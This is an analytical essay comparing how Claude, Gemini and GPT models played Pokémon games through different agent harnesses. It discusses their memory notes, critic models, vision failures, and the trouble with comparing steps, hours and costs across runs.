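The stretches in which Gemini forgot its pathfinder came when its Pokémon were low on health or had few uses of their moves left. During them, it repeatedly reasoned that it had to heal or leave the dungeon at once. Google's researchers call this "agent panic". They report observing a link with poorer reasoning but did not measure it, and they add that viewers in the Twitch chat had noticed it too.

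Part of the link could be a coincidence, since a team tends to be weak deep inside a cave, after many fights, where decisions are hard anyway. The history may also make things worse, because each alarmed-sounding paragraph stays in the context until the next summary, and Gemini rereads it on every call.

An experimenter could lower the team's health in a saved game and change nothing else. If Gemini immediately stops calling the pathfinder, the problem is in the model. If it stops only after dozens of turns of writing that it has to escape, the accumulated text is probably the cause, and summarizing sooner might help.

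Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a similar habit in long tasks outside Pokémon. It tended to finish its work too early as it approached the limit of its context window. Anthropic found that compaction alone did not fix this, and its developers had to clear the context completely and start a fresh instance with a written handover. The habit disappeared when they switched to Opus 4.5, and the resets that Sonnet 4.5 had needed became what Anthropic calls "dead weight".

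### Long notes on wrong ideas

A commenter who had followed the Claude stream and run similar experiments said that Claude wrote many notes about its wrong ideas while it was stuck. When it finally tried the right thing, the solution worked immediately and seemed easy, so Claude might write one note about it, or none. The next time it came to the same place, its notes were mostly or entirely bad advice.

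The likely reason is that the model has no sense of how long anything took. A person who spends three days looking for a door remembers the three days, but Claude had only the latest summary and its recent history, in which finding the door was just another event. The anonymous experimenter whose harness was adapted from Hershey's made the same point and did not count missing memory itself among the models' worst problems.

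It looks like a better harness could fix this failure. The harness can read the current area from game memory, so it can count the steps the character spends there and display a message when the character leaves, such as "You spent 9,000 steps here. Write down what worked." If Claude then recorded the solution, the cause was its missing sense of time. If it still wrote about dead ends, the problem would be its judgement of what matters.

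Better judgement doesn't remove the risk entirely. Viewers report that Opus 4.6 once wrote a note on what the floor switches in Victory Road look like, which helped it with later puzzles, and then deleted the note while tidying its files. Opus 4.5 showed a similar weakness during its weeks in Silph Co., where it remained convinced that the items on the floor were worthless even though it needed one of them.

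### Two sets of notes at 14,000 steps

Anthropic published a comparison of the notes an older and a newer model kept while playing Pokémon. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files and was still in the second town. Its notes were close to a transcript of what characters in the game had said, and two of the files were near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had three badges and 10 files sorted into directories, including a file of lessons from its own failures.

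The published samples contain very different kinds of notes. Sonnet 3.5's file explains that one caterpillar has poison and the other doesn't, and advises healing if poisoned. Opus 4.6's file gives advice that anyone who has played the game would recognise as useful. It tells the player to knock out a Bellsprout with Bite before it can use its sleep move, to throw away surplus items before a dungeon because the bag holds only 20, and to try every entrance to a maze of spinning tiles because different starting positions lead to different places.

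Opus 4.6 also recorded that a wall was "CONFIRMED SOLID" along a stated range of coordinates, and gave the step at which it had checked. This note sounds about as confident as Claude 3.7's note about the eastern barrier, but a later reader can see which tiles it covers and test the others.

Anthropic does not say whether the two models played in the same harness, and they may not have. Sonnet 3.5 came out before the public stream began. According to the viewer's reconstruction, the first public harness had a knowledge base with sections, but both models in the comparison had files. Hershey may have used files in an early version and gone back to them later, or someone may have rerun Sonnet 3.5 in a newer harness. The two runs may also have allowed different numbers of button presses per step.

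Even if the models had used the same harness, the comparison would not show whether better notes led to more progress or the reverse. Good notes probably help a model advance, but a model that has earned three badges has also seen more worth writing about than one still in the second town. Luck may also have widened the gap, since Anthropic presents one run of each model, chosen to illustrate how Claude's use of memory has improved.

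Swapping notes between models would help show whether Sonnet 3.5 is held back by how it writes notes or how it uses them. One copy of Sonnet 3.5 would get a saved game with three badges and Opus 4.6's files. Another would get the same game with files it wrote itself after playing up to that point with help. If the first copy does much better, poor note-writing held the old model back. If both wander about in the same way, Sonnet 3.5 can't use good notes either, and a better memory folder wouldn't help it. Repeating this with Opus 4.6 as the player would show how much a strong reader can get out of poor notes.

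### Does a critic help?

A critic, meaning a second model call that only looks for mistakes, seems an obvious remedy for most of these failures. It might notice, for example, that the player has walked round the same building for a day. The anonymous experimenter reintroduced a critic for this reason, called it whenever the harness summarised the history, and found it sometimes very helpful in breaking loops.

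A critic can also spread the mistakes it should catch. In the experimenter's runs, it occasionally picked up a hallucination from the main conversation and repeated it. Google's researchers found the same problem on the larger stream and trace some of Gemini's fixations partly to Guidance Gemini. Guidance Gemini was the same model as the player and read the same context, so it was likely to share the player's mistakes. A critic that has also learned about the TEA from the remakes is unlikely to object when the player goes looking for it, and its agreement repeats the false belief in one more place.

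The experimenter thought that the critic helped more than it hurt. To see what that would require, suppose that between one check and the next, a sound context has probability p of picking up a serious false belief and becoming poisoned, and a poisoned context has probability q of getting rid of it. In the long run, the context becomes poisoned as often as it recovers, so it is poisoned for a fraction p / (p + q) of the time.

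With invented values of p = 0.005 for the rate of new false beliefs and q = 0.02 for the rate of recovery, a player on its own has a poisoned context 20 percent of the time. Adding a critic that doubles p to 0.01 but raises q to 0.1 reduces that share to about 9 percent. With a check every 25 turns, the critic also shortens the average false belief from 1,250 turns to 250. A critic increases the poisoned share only if it multiplies p by more than it multiplies q.

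Neither the Gemini report nor the viewers' accounts give the counts needed to estimate p and q. An experimenter could get them by replaying saved games with the critic on and off. They could also test a critic that sees only recent screenshots and facts from game memory, without the player's goals and summaries. If that critic passes on fewer false beliefs, the shared context was the problem. If it passes on just as many, the shared training probably was, and a critic built on a different company's model might do better.

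On the Claude stream, the critic was at best a partial remedy. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, an early assessment, blamed Claude's slow progress on poor memory and weak executive function (the ability to set priorities and change plans), which persisted despite the knowledge base and the critic. Opus 4.7 later finished the game without a critic, so a strong enough model can do without one, but Claude 3.7 might have done even worse without it.

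## Different models in different harnesses: Claude, Gemini and GPT in 2025

The best-known comparison of 2025 was between a Claude run that stalled and a Gemini run that finished. In the run that Anthropic published in February, Claude 3.7 Sonnet earned its third badge after about 35,000 actions. On the public stream it reached three badges again, then passed 200,000 actions without a fourth, and Hershey ended the run. Gemini 2.5 Pro became Champion of Pokémon Blue on May 2, after 813 hours and about 106,500 actions. In August, OpenAI's GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps. These figures do not rank the models by themselves, because the models played in different harnesses.

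### What the companies claimed

Anthropic compared Claude 3.7 only with earlier Claude models. It wanted to show how far a general model had got, and *Claude Plays Pokemon* stresses that nobody had explicitly trained the model to play.

In April, Logan Kilpatrick, product lead for Google's AI Studio, posted a chart of Gemini's progress with a caveat about the agent harness. Gemini was then nearly twice as far through the game as Claude, after about 68,000 actions to Claude's 215,000. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* interpreted the post as a claim that Gemini had substantially surpassed Claude. A commenter called this a straw man, saying that nobody at Google had made that claim and that everyone could see the stream was for fun.

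The claim that Gemini had proved the better player came mostly from viewers. *Gemini 2.5* mentions the Claude stream only as an experiment in a similar spirit, and it cautions that other agents may press a different number of buttons per action or define an action differently. Zhang asked readers not to treat his stream as a benchmark, and he wrote on Reddit in April 2025 that he saw no obvious difference between the two models.

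### Gemini's five weeks

Gemini's first run contains some good examples of long plans. It needed the move Flash to light a dark cave, and it completed a series of errands that made sense only as parts of that plan. It caught ten Pokémon, went back to find the assistant who gives out the move in return, caught a Pikachu in a forest near the start of the game, swapped it into the team at a computer and taught it the move.

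Gemini had more trouble in the Safari Zone, where each visit costs 500 of the game's currency and ends after 500 steps. It needed 17 visits to get both of the moves it was looking for, and one visit failed because its bag was full when it reached an item it needed. Repeated visits were risky, because a player who runs out of money there can be practically stuck for good.

Google's researchers put the run's length at 813 hours, and one viewer's tally gives 816. Karten and colleagues put Gemini's finish at 406 hours, but that is the time of its second run. The number of actions is less certain, because the stream's timer and action counter were not running for roughly the first 48 hours. Zhang later corrected the timer but not the counter, because he couldn't tell how many actions were missing. At the run's average of about 130 an hour, about 6,000 actions would be missing, nearly as many as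 GPT-5 later needed for the entire game.

### What differed besides the model

**The harness.** Gemini's text map and tile labels favoured Gemini, and the navigator favoured Claude, probably by less. Gemini was already in the Rocket Hideout when Zhang added the pathfinder on April 14, and the boulder helper came later, in Victory Road. Neither tool can explain how Gemini got as far as the Hideout, though both may explain how it finished. The map and labels may explain the earlier progress, but the stream had no matching run without them to show their effect.

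Small changes around a model can have effects as large as the April gap between Claude and Gemini, which was about threefold in actions used. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes such a case on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents explore unfamiliar 2D games through a deliberately plain harness. However, OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, and the games are not Pokémon.

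Claude played Red and Gemini played Blue, but the difference hardly matters because the maps and order of events are identical. Gemini taught the move Cut to a Bellsprout, which appears in the wild in Blue but not in Red. A Red player can find an Oddish in the same places and teach it Cut instead.

Zhang's fixes during the run favoured Gemini. He added tools, limited its use of escape items, and edited the prompt to discourage it from planning routes across several floors, because he had noticed that it was starting to hallucinate. The Rocket Hideout allows a before-and-after comparison for the pathfinder, but there is none for the prompt edits, so their effect is unknown.

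Zhang answers on *Gemini Plays Pokemon* that the Claude stream had gone through similar refinements before it went public. That's fair, but Hershey could tune his harness only for the places Claude had reached, while Zhang kept tuning his up to the last cave before the Elite Four. Gemini's second run used the finished tools, with no repairs along the way, and took half as many hours as the first, so Gemini didn't depend on Zhang's live rescues once it had the tools.

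Zhang's one specific hint, to talk twice to the gang member who drops the Lift Key, favoured Gemini. It could have saved anything from a few minutes to weeks of wandering. It can't have helped Gemini to its third badge, since the Hideout, where the key is found, comes later in the game.

**Recalled knowledge of the games.** All of these models were trained on a lot of text about Pokémon, and what they recalled could help or hurt. For example, in Cerulean City, the town of the second Gym, a policeman moves away from the door of a burgled house after the player visits Bill. The way south leads through that house and out of a hole in its back wall. A model that recalls this walks straight to the house, while one that doesn't may search the edges of the town for days. Viewers counted the route from Cerulean to Vermilion City, the town of the third Gym, among the biggest delays for the earlier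 Claude models.

Zhang's harness gave Gemini an extra way to use what it remembered from training. Guidance Gemini, the critic, ended its reviews with a "Walkthrough" of what to do next, based only on that memory. When the memory was correct, this was close to having a guidebook, but when it was wrong, the Walkthrough could send the player after things like the TEA. The two effects can't be separated using the streams. It would have been easy to ask each model, away from the game, how to leave Cerulean City, but the answers would have measured only part of the advantage, because a model may not use what it knows while playing. In its second run, Gemini treated the item Full Heal as if it restored health, although it answers correctly when asked directly.

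Luck makes single runs hard to compare. Gemini's full bag in the Safari Zone was bad luck, and Claude took very different amounts of time to leave Mt. Moon on different attempts. The LessWrong post estimates that a rigorous comparison would need at least ten full playthroughs and take perhaps a year, by which time new models would be out. Even over the short stretch from the start of Pokémon Emerald to its first Gym badge, when Karten and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly in the same harness, its times ranged from under six and a half hours to almost 21.

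### The GPT stream

By the end of May 2025, OpenAI's o3 was playing Red on Jonathan Verron's stream. Kicevski (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 Model Tackles Pokémon Red Live on Twitch, Sharing Every Move*, described a model that explained each decision, read a map and saved memories. GPT-5 took over in August, and Mein-MMO's *ChatGPT has been playing Pokémon on the GameBoy for a week* lists the parts of the harness viewers could see: screenshots, a minimap, a set of goals and the model's criticism of its own play. This harness is much closer to Zhang's design than to Hershey's. According to one long-time viewer, such a minimap fills in only as the model explores, so the model is prompted to explore nearly everything first. It then has a map it can read even if it interprets screenshots poorly.

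According to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*, o3 needed 18,184 steps to finish Red and GPT-5 needed 6,470. This is one of the better comparisons from 2025 because the developer and the game stayed the same. It assumes that Verron left the harness roughly unchanged between the two runs, since any improvements he made would be credited to GPT-5. The earlier result is also a little unclear, because Mein-MMO wrote that a past version had failed miserably. Perhaps o3 failed in one attempt and finished in another.

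GPT-5.1 then finished Pokémon Crystal, a longer and more complex sequel, in 9,454 steps and 108 hours. The same viewer called its harness fairly minimal and guessed that a person would need about a third of that time. The harness still included a map, which the Claude harness lacked. Verron's harness kept changing, and in 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed on his stream with only a view of the screen.

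### Steps, presses, hours and dollars

| Run | Game | Result | Steps | Hours | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, public run** | Red | 3 badges | about 215,000 by April 19 | roughly 1,100 | about 19 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run** | Blue | Finished | about 106,500 | 813 to 816 | about 27 |
| **o3** | Red | Finished | 18,184 | unknown | unknown |
| **GPT-5** | Red | Finished | 6,470 | about a week | about 90 |
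| **GPT-5.1** | Crystal | Finished | 9,454 | 108 | about 41 |

Some of these hours are estimates. Claude's are extrapolated from its last 97,000 or so actions, which took about 500 hours, assuming a constant pace throughout. GPT-5's figure is based on Mein-MMO's report that the model had been playing for a week and had not quite finished.

The two GPT runs rank differently by steps than by hours. GPT-5 played a shorter game than GPT-5.1 and took fewer steps, but it spent more hours. The gap between Claude and Gemini is also smaller in hours than in actions. In April, Gemini had used about a third as many actions as Claude but close to half as many hours, because it took longer over each action.

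A step on the GPT stream must often have covered several button presses. A scripted bot built purely for speed still needs about 108 minutes to finish Red, and the character crosses nearly four tiles a second. If the bot spends only half its time walking, it covers about 12,000 tiles, almost twice GPT-5's number of steps. TechRadar called GPT-5's result a record "time" and wrote of the steps as if the character had walked them, which cannot be right given that distance. In the cave from the section on navigation, the six moves to the ladder could count as one step or six, depending on whether the model sent them together.

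Google's researchers count an action each time Gemini sends a sequence of presses to the game. The count leaves out calls made for other purposes. If Guidance Gemini had reviewed play every 25 turns throughout the first run, it would have added more than 4,000 calls. The pathfinder lowers the count further, because one long call that isn't counted can replace dozens of actions. Claude's navigator also reduces the number of actions, but ordinary code does the planning, so Claude doesn't have to reason through it.

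Google's researchers prefer hours because they include everything that takes time. That includes the speed of the company's servers and the pauses that a harness puts between presses. A model that thinks for 90 seconds on slow hardware does not do the same amount of thinking as one that thinks for 90 seconds on fast hardware.

A business would care about cost, which is the hardest unit to work out. *Research Notes* estimates $1,500 for 50,000 steps with Claude, or three cents a step. At that rate, Claude's 215,000 steps would cost about $6,500. The same rate would put GPT-5's entire game at less than $200, but this is surely far too low if each of its steps contained several times as much reasoning. Prices also differ between companies. Even with the same harness, different units can rank models differently. In the Emerald test by Karten and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest model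 but used more actions than Gemini 3 Pro.

The choice of unit matters especially for coherence. If a harness summarised the history every 100 steps, GPT-5's run on Red would contain about 65 summaries and Gemini's first run more than 1,000, so GPT-5 would have had far fewer chances to lose its plan. A low step count can therefore come from excellent coherence or from a setup that demands less of it.

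### Whether finishing settles it

We can avoid these difficulties by comparing which model finished the game. Gemini became Champion and Claude 3.7 did not, and correcting for hints or seconds per step doesn't change that. This is a reasonable reply to much of the argument above. Gemini was also further ahead in April by every available measure, so Gemini and its harness together clearly outperformed Claude and its harness. Finishing the game also shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro could keep a usable set of goals for five weeks, at least with Zhang's tools and with Zhang watching.

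Gemini finished first, but with more help from its harness, so the result doesn't establish that it was the better model. A better model could explain the win, but so could a better harness around an equal or slightly worse model. If Claude had finished first with its sparser harness, the case that it was the better model would have been fairly strong, because extra help seldom hurts. *Research Notes* tested Claude, Gemini and o3 in one harness, but nobody in 2025 ran all the models through the whole game that way. Doing so would have taken a lot of time and money, and each stream's developer had free use of only one company's models.

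Finishing is also a weaker sign of coherence than it sounds. Since a defeat never ends the game, a player that avoids getting permanently stuck will finish if it has enough time. In 2014, thousands of Twitch Plays Pokémon viewers typed commands at the same time and finished Red in a little over 16 days, less than half of Gemini's time. Many of them knew the game well, but no single player was carrying out a plan. Claude's run has no finishing time only because Hershey ended it, and it would have needed more than 200,000 actions to finish.

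Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-5 all had a map and finished in 2025. The Claude models had no map, and none of them finished that year. Google and OpenAI having better models could explain this difference, and so could the map.

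## Successive Claude models in a slowly changing harness

The Claude stream provides a comparison that was missing in 2025, between successive models in a similar harness. After Claude 3.7 Sonnet, seven newer Claude models played Pokémon Red under the same developer, in a harness that still had no map. The last of them, Opus 4.7, finished the game in May 2026. Most of that progress probably came from the models, but Hershey also changed the harness between them, and several changes concerned places where Claude had been stuck.

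The step counts and anecdotes come mostly from viewers. The fullest account of the last three models is *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* (2026), a LessWrong post by a friend of Julian Bradshaw, edited by Bradshaw. The friend openly hoped Claude would win, but plays down the result and describes Opus 4.7 as smarter than its predecessors, though not a big leap. The part on Opus 4.6 is the thinnest, because the friend didn't follow that run closely and relied on step counts from Reddit.

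### Seven models, one finish

| Model | Furthest point | Steps | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5** | No further in the story than Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No reliable counts | Rocket Hideout and the fourth Gym |
| **Opus 4.5** | Victory Road, with all eight badges | About 230,000 by early 2026 | Silph Co., the Cinnabar mansion, then the boulder puzzles |
| **Opus 4.6** | Victory Road, with one boulder puzzle solved | About 30,000 to get there, then months without progress | The boulder puzzles |
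| **Opus 4.7** | Champion, May 2026 | Not comparable with the others | Leaving puzzles before solving them |

The first four models show no progress from one to the next when measured by badges, although one long-time viewer reports that they reached the usual sticking points faster than Claude 3.7 had. Opus 4.5 then earned all eight badges. Opus 4.6 got stuck in the same cave as Opus 4.5 but arrived there in roughly a seventh of the steps. Badge counts therefore jump at Opus 4.5 and stay the same at Opus 4.6, although the second improvement may have been larger.

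Hershey restarted the game when a new model came out, so how long each model could try depended on Anthropic's release dates. Opus 4.5 had about two weeks in Victory Road before Opus 4.6 replaced it, while Opus 4.6 had months. Nobody knows whether Opus 4.5 would eventually have blundered through, as it had done elsewhere.

### Where Opus 4.5 spent its steps

Opus 4.5 started fast, crossing Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps, where Claude 3.7 had once spent 78 hours. Its first long stall came at the fourth Gym, Erika's in Celadon City, where the player has to cut down a small tree to reach the entrance. The model knew that the move Cut had something to do with getting in, but it spent about four days, or 8,000 steps, circling the top of the building and trying to cut through the roof.

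Claude then gave up and went to the Rocket Hideout, which the game allows. More than 13,000 steps later it returned to the Gym and found the tree almost at once. It had spent about 9,000 of those steps at one spot in the Hideout. Claude had correctly placed its goal to the right, but the only way forward was over two spinner tiles pointing left. It reached the spinners dozens of times and, by one viewer's count, noticed them on fewer than five of those visits. Zhang had responded to the same kind of trap on B3F by giving Gemini the pathfinder, but Hershey let Claude continue.

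Silph Co. began at about step 29,000 and took Opus 4.5 just over 50,000 steps. Its locked doors need a Card Key, which lies on the floor of one of the eleven storeys and, like any other item, appears as a small ball. Opus 4.5 believed that items on the floor were worthless, and it usually missed the ball or mistook it for an irrelevant person, although the harness put a small text label on items and people. It checked the same floors for weeks because it couldn't keep adequate notes on a building of that size. Then, on one trip, it picked up the ball for no reason that viewers could see.

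Claude kept its goal in Silph Co. and searched for the key for weeks, but it failed to correct one false belief about where keys can be. Long-run coherence includes correcting mistakes as well as persisting toward a goal, and Claude did very little correcting here.

Claude got through the Safari Zone, which viewers had feared, in only about 8,000 steps. It searched the park fairly systematically and got the move for crossing water. It ignored the Gold Teeth, an item that the park's warden exchanges for Strength, the move that pushes boulders. Much later, when it needed Strength, it went back and used its notes to find the right place quickly.

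The mansion on Cinnabar Island took Claude 112,000 steps, or around four weeks of non-stop play at the pace of the run's first 300 hours. Every switch in the mansion flips the same setting, so the building has only two layouts, and the player needs to remember which one is active. Claude never connected its switch presses with the barriers, and it kept recording mistakes in its notes. A note that a corridor is blocked is true in only one layout, so notes that omit the switch setting are misleading. Bradshaw's friend suggests that Claude eventually found the key by chance, like infinite monkeys typing Shakespeare.

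Opus 4.5 spent about 162,000 of its 230,000 steps, or 70 percent, in Silph Co. and the mansion, and both stalls ended more or less by chance. Having no time limit therefore helped it a lot in earning eight badges. If Hershey had stopped the run at 60,000 steps, Opus 4.5 would still have been in Silph Co.

### Vision, notes and loops

The most obvious improvement was in vision. Early in the game, the player chooses a first Pokémon from three balls on a table. At the time of Claude 3.7, one viewer found that every model they tried on this screen had trouble locating the balls, and some took the wrong Pokémon by accident. Opus 4.5 handled the screen easily, and it also recognised doors, Gyms and Pokémon Centers as soon as they appeared.

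But what Opus 4.5 noticed depended on what it was looking for. It walked past the tree near Erika's Gym while searching for an open path, then spotted it minutes later, after giving up on the path. In the Hideout, after hours of looking for the lift, it mistook a grey wall for one. These mistakes would hardly show up in a test that asks a model to describe a picture, because they got worse when Claude was close to something it needed.

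Opus 4.7 made fewer mistakes of this kind. It can see the small trees, though it doesn't always realise that it can cut them, and it can read the direction of the arrows in the Hideout after zooming in. This agrees with Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), which claims substantially better vision and a higher image resolution. The higher resolution alone can't explain much, since a Game Boy picture has only 160 by 144 pixels. Opus 4.7 still misread some things. In Silph Co. it mistook a door for a conveyor belt, so it couldn't work out how to use the Card Key. It gave up, did something else, and solved the problem when it came back.

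Later models also made better use of their notes. Claude 3.7 wrote a lot of notes but rarely seemed to read them. Opus 4.5 could usually repeat a route it had written down, and it often referred to what had happened in the last 15 minutes or so. This also made it more dependent on its notes. Opus 4.7 recorded its solutions to the boulder puzzles well enough to solve each puzzle again several times.

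The models' improvement at getting out of loops is hard to measure. Opus 4.5 was better than earlier models at noticing that events were repeating within its context window, and it quickly got through areas where they had spent days on trial and error. Bradshaw's friend thinks Opus 4.7 is better still, though a little more stubborn than Opus 4.6.

Opus 4.7 gave up sooner, including on things it could have finished. One commenter under the post says it had some difficulty in Rock Tunnel, a dark cave, and left to get Flash. Human players need Flash to light the cave, but Claude's harness already marks the walkable tiles, so Claude didn't need it. Claude also went back and forth between dungeons that it could have solved one at a time. Anthropic's announcement claims that Opus 4.7 handles long-running tasks "with rigor and consistency". Finishing the game partly supports that claim, but the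 commenter's log of entrances and exits shows more switching between unfinished tasks than in earlier runs.

Opus 4.7 played best at the end of the game. It needed a couple of attempts at the Elite Four and lost one close match to Blue, the rival and final opponent. Before trying again, it bought healing items and revives, and in the last battle it remembered that it had a revive left. Earlier models often failed to prepare for anything beyond their next task, so this is good evidence of planning, though from a single run.

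### The switches in Victory Road

The floor switch in each boulder puzzle looks like a small circle. According to Bradshaw and his friend, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 couldn't see it. Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle anyway by pushing the boulder to every tile it could reach, but later puzzles had more possible positions for the boulder, and the model began to doubt that there was a switch.

Doubt is the right response to a search that really has been thorough. Suppose Claude is 95 percent sure that a switch exists and thinks it equally likely to be on any floor tile. If it has tried a fraction f of the tiles without success, its confidence should be

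0.95(1 − f) / (0.95(1 − f) + 0.05)

which is about 66 percent at f = 0.9 and 28 percent at f = 0.98. The trouble comes from f. A model that keeps poor records of where the boulder has been may think it has tried nearly everything when it has tried half, and then it will abandon a true belief for what looks like a good reason.

One commenter disputes that the problem was vision. Opus 4.6 noticed that the tile looked different, and so did Opus 4.5, as far as the commenter recalls. The model often assumed that the tile was floor decoration or an item, and it showed little interest in items. Sometimes it guessed that the tile was a switch and pushed the boulder there on purpose. But it mostly failed to look for the odd tile first and then plan the pushes. A child playing in the 1990s didn't know what the switches looked like either, but would remember what an item looks like and try the one tile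 that stands out.

The commenter's account is more detailed, and it fits the note about the switches that Opus 4.6 wrote and later deleted, since the model must have seen a switch to describe what it looks like. But poor vision could still have contributed, because a faint impression of a circle is easier to dismiss than a clear one. To help settle the question, one could show Opus 4.6 a still picture of the room, with no history, and ask it which tile a boulder should go on. If it picked the circle at once, the weakness would lie in how it played rather than in what it could see.

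Opus 4.7 saw the switches without zooming in, which was enough for it to solve the boulder puzzles, although it still reasoned slowly about the pushes. In one puzzle it took nearly a day to realise that it should keep pushing the boulder left, even though its notes and stored screenshots both showed a switch on the left.

This makes finishing the game a threshold effect. The obstacles mostly come one after another, so a model that can hardly pass one of them may not finish, however much it improves elsewhere. If a model has a chance r of passing an obstacle at each step, it needs 1/r steps on average, and the whole game takes the sum of these. Opus 4.6 needed fewer steps than its predecessors for almost every obstacle, but it needed so many for Victory Road that the total barely changed. Opus 4.7 was not better than Opus 4.6 at everything, but it finished because it improved on Victory Road.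 Hershey had more or less predicted this in April 2025, when he told Engadget that Claude might beat the game with "a small, tiny set of skills" and that the benchmark would then become less interesting.

### What Hershey changed

Hershey kept a public document of harness changes between models. Levine, a LessWrong user, copied part of the list for Opus 4.5. Bradshaw and his friend describe the changes for Opus 4.7 and some removals they don't date exactly.

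| When | Change | Could it explain a gain? |
|---|---|---|
| **For Opus 4.5, late 2025** | Navigator can cross water | Not at the Hideout or Erika's Gym, since Claude gets the move for it later |
| | Navigator treats spinner and teleport tiles as blocked | Yes, in the Hideout, and perhaps in Silph Co. |
| | Screenshot waits until the character stops spinning | Yes, in the Hideout |
| | Navigator accepts side entrances to gates, the small buildings across some roads | A little, by saving time |
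| | Removal of many prompts tailored to the game | No, it made the game harder |
| **By Opus 4.7, dates unclear** | Removal of the critic | Only if the critic had been spreading errors |
| | Removal of visual hints and general advice | Probably not |
| | End of the limits on memory files | Perhaps, for a model that takes good notes |
| **For Opus 4.7, spring 2026** | Zoom tool | A little, in the Hideout, but not at the boulder switches |
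| | Storage of screenshots | A little |
| | More button presses in one step | Yes, for step counts, and perhaps for progress |

The spinner changes matter most for judging Opus 4.5. Before them, the navigator could plan a path across a spinner, which would send the character somewhere else. The harness could also take its screenshot while the character was still sliding. According to Hershey's document, the model had no way to detect what had happened. Fixing faults in his own software seems fair, but the Hideout was where earlier Claude models had been stuck for months. Opus 4.5 was the first to get the Lift Key there, and no one has reported trying Sonnet 4.5 with the repaired navigator.

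The change might also have done some harm. If the harness showed spinners as blocked, that could explain why Claude overlooked the two arrows and lost 9,000 steps. Viewers who knew the earlier runs still thought the Hideout had become easier overall, though far from trivial.

Erika's Gym is better evidence that the model itself improved. It had stopped earlier Claude models too, and none of the listed changes helps with a tree. Opus 4.5 got past it with fewer prompts than its predecessors had. The comparison of Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 is probably cleaner still, because the viewers' accounts describe no harness change made for Opus 4.6, although some of the undated removals could have been made then. But the comparison rests on one run of each model, and with better luck Opus 4.5 might have picked up the Card Key in its first week.

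The new tools for Opus 4.7 seem to have been less important than they sound. Hershey very likely added the zoom because Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had struggled with the switches, but Opus 4.7 didn't need it for them. The stored screenshots helped in Cerulean City, where Claude walked past the Pokémon Center because it expected a red roof and the building's was blue. When it later saw the shop, it used a saved screenshot to work out which building was which. Bradshaw's friend doubts that the stored screenshots determined the run's outcome, and nothing in Victory Road suggests otherwise.

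### How pure a test

Many viewers regard the Claude stream as a purer test of a model than the Gemini and GPT streams, because its harness is simple and Hershey mostly leaves Claude alone. They have a good case, since Hershey did not add a helper for each place where Claude stalled, and he left Opus 4.5 in the mansion for 112,000 steps. Most of the removals from the harness also make the later results more impressive.

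But the harness was not constant. When a reader objected that changing it seemed to defeat the point, Bradshaw and his friend replied that it had changed fairly frequently and that Pokémon is too long and expensive to be a rigorous benchmark. Hershey also had a reason to change the harness. He told Mint that the project was an exercise in learning to build the software around an agent, and that he passes on what he learns to Anthropic's customers.

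In the notation of the four-cell table, viewers observed Y(Opus 4.6, old harness) and Y(Opus 4.7, new harness). The most useful missing cell is Y(Opus 4.6, new harness). Two readers separately asked about it, and nobody could answer. Testing it wouldn't require a full playthrough. Starting Opus 4.6 from a saved game at the entrance to Victory Road, with its own notes, would test the part that matters. If it solved the puzzles with the new tools, much of the credit for the finish would belong to Hershey rather than the model.

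A sparse harness is also not necessarily a good test of coherence, because Claude's results in it depended heavily on vision, which Bradshaw's friend considers arguably separate from general reasoning. If the harness had labelled the switches, viewers would have learned less about Claude's vision but more about its planning. The stream is a purer test of the whole model, including its vision, but not of coherence alone.

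Some viewers question the value of testing a model with little help. One argued that companies will always give a working model the best harness and a lot of human help, so its performance alone isn't what counts. Another replied that driving tests and job interviews also allow very little help, even though people have help afterwards. The first viewer wasn't sure the comparison holds, because taking away a good harness may be more like testing someone with part of the brain switched off. The brain analogy is probably closer to the truth for memory, since a language model can't keep a month of play in mind without outside software, but it is less convincing for a label on a floor switch.

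Newer models can also do better by recalling more of the game's walkthroughs. Bradshaw's friend says the first Gemini run got much further than the early Claude because Gemini remembered that the way out of Cerulean City was a tree on the east side. The friend adds that later Claude models knew this too. If so, some of Claude's gain in the early game comes from better memory of the internet. Memory can't explain much of the gain in the mazes, because the models seem to know almost nothing about how to solve individual puzzles.

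One reader wondered whether Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on Pokémon after all the publicity. The reply under the post was that Anthropic would have done so earlier if it were going to, and that the improvement was gradual and similar in kind to previous ones. This argument is reasonable but indirect, since only Anthropic knows what it trained on.

### Fewer steps, perhaps more presses

Step counts work reasonably well for comparing the models up to Opus 4.6, but not for Opus 4.7, because Hershey let it queue longer sequences of button presses in one step and press A several times in a row during dialogue and menus. One commenter thinks Opus 4.7 probably needed more button presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress, even where it took fewer steps. The commenter adds that older models might have made more mistakes with the longer sequences, so the change would not necessarily have lowered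 Opus 4.6's step count.

The change may also have helped Claude remember. Wild Pokémon attack constantly in Victory Road, and running away takes several presses to get through the text and menus. With one step per press, each encounter fills part of the context window with trivial reasoning. As an invented example, suppose a player meets 100 wild Pokémon in the cave, each escape takes five presses, and the harness summarises the history every 100 steps. The encounters then cause about five summaries, each of which can lose the state of a puzzle. If each escape takes two steps instead, they cause about two. Another commenter thought this change mattered more than the zoom tool but admitted that its effect was hard to estimate.

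Charts of steps per milestone also hide differences in the order of play. They show progress as a line that only goes up, but the game doesn't fix the order of many milestones. Opus 4.7 often entered a dungeon, left to do other things and finished it much later, so the order on the chart is partly the chart maker's choice.

### The run without Dig

The move Dig, which caused Claude 3.7's loops in Mt. Moon, returns the player to a cave's entrance. Viewers consider it a disaster for Claude, which tended to use it when confused and so lost its progress. Using Dig in Victory Road would also reset the boulder puzzles.

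Opus 4.7 never had Dig. When it found the item that teaches the move, none of the six Pokémon on its full team could learn it, and it later threw the item away to make room in its bag. This was luck, since Claude wasn't trying to avoid Dig.

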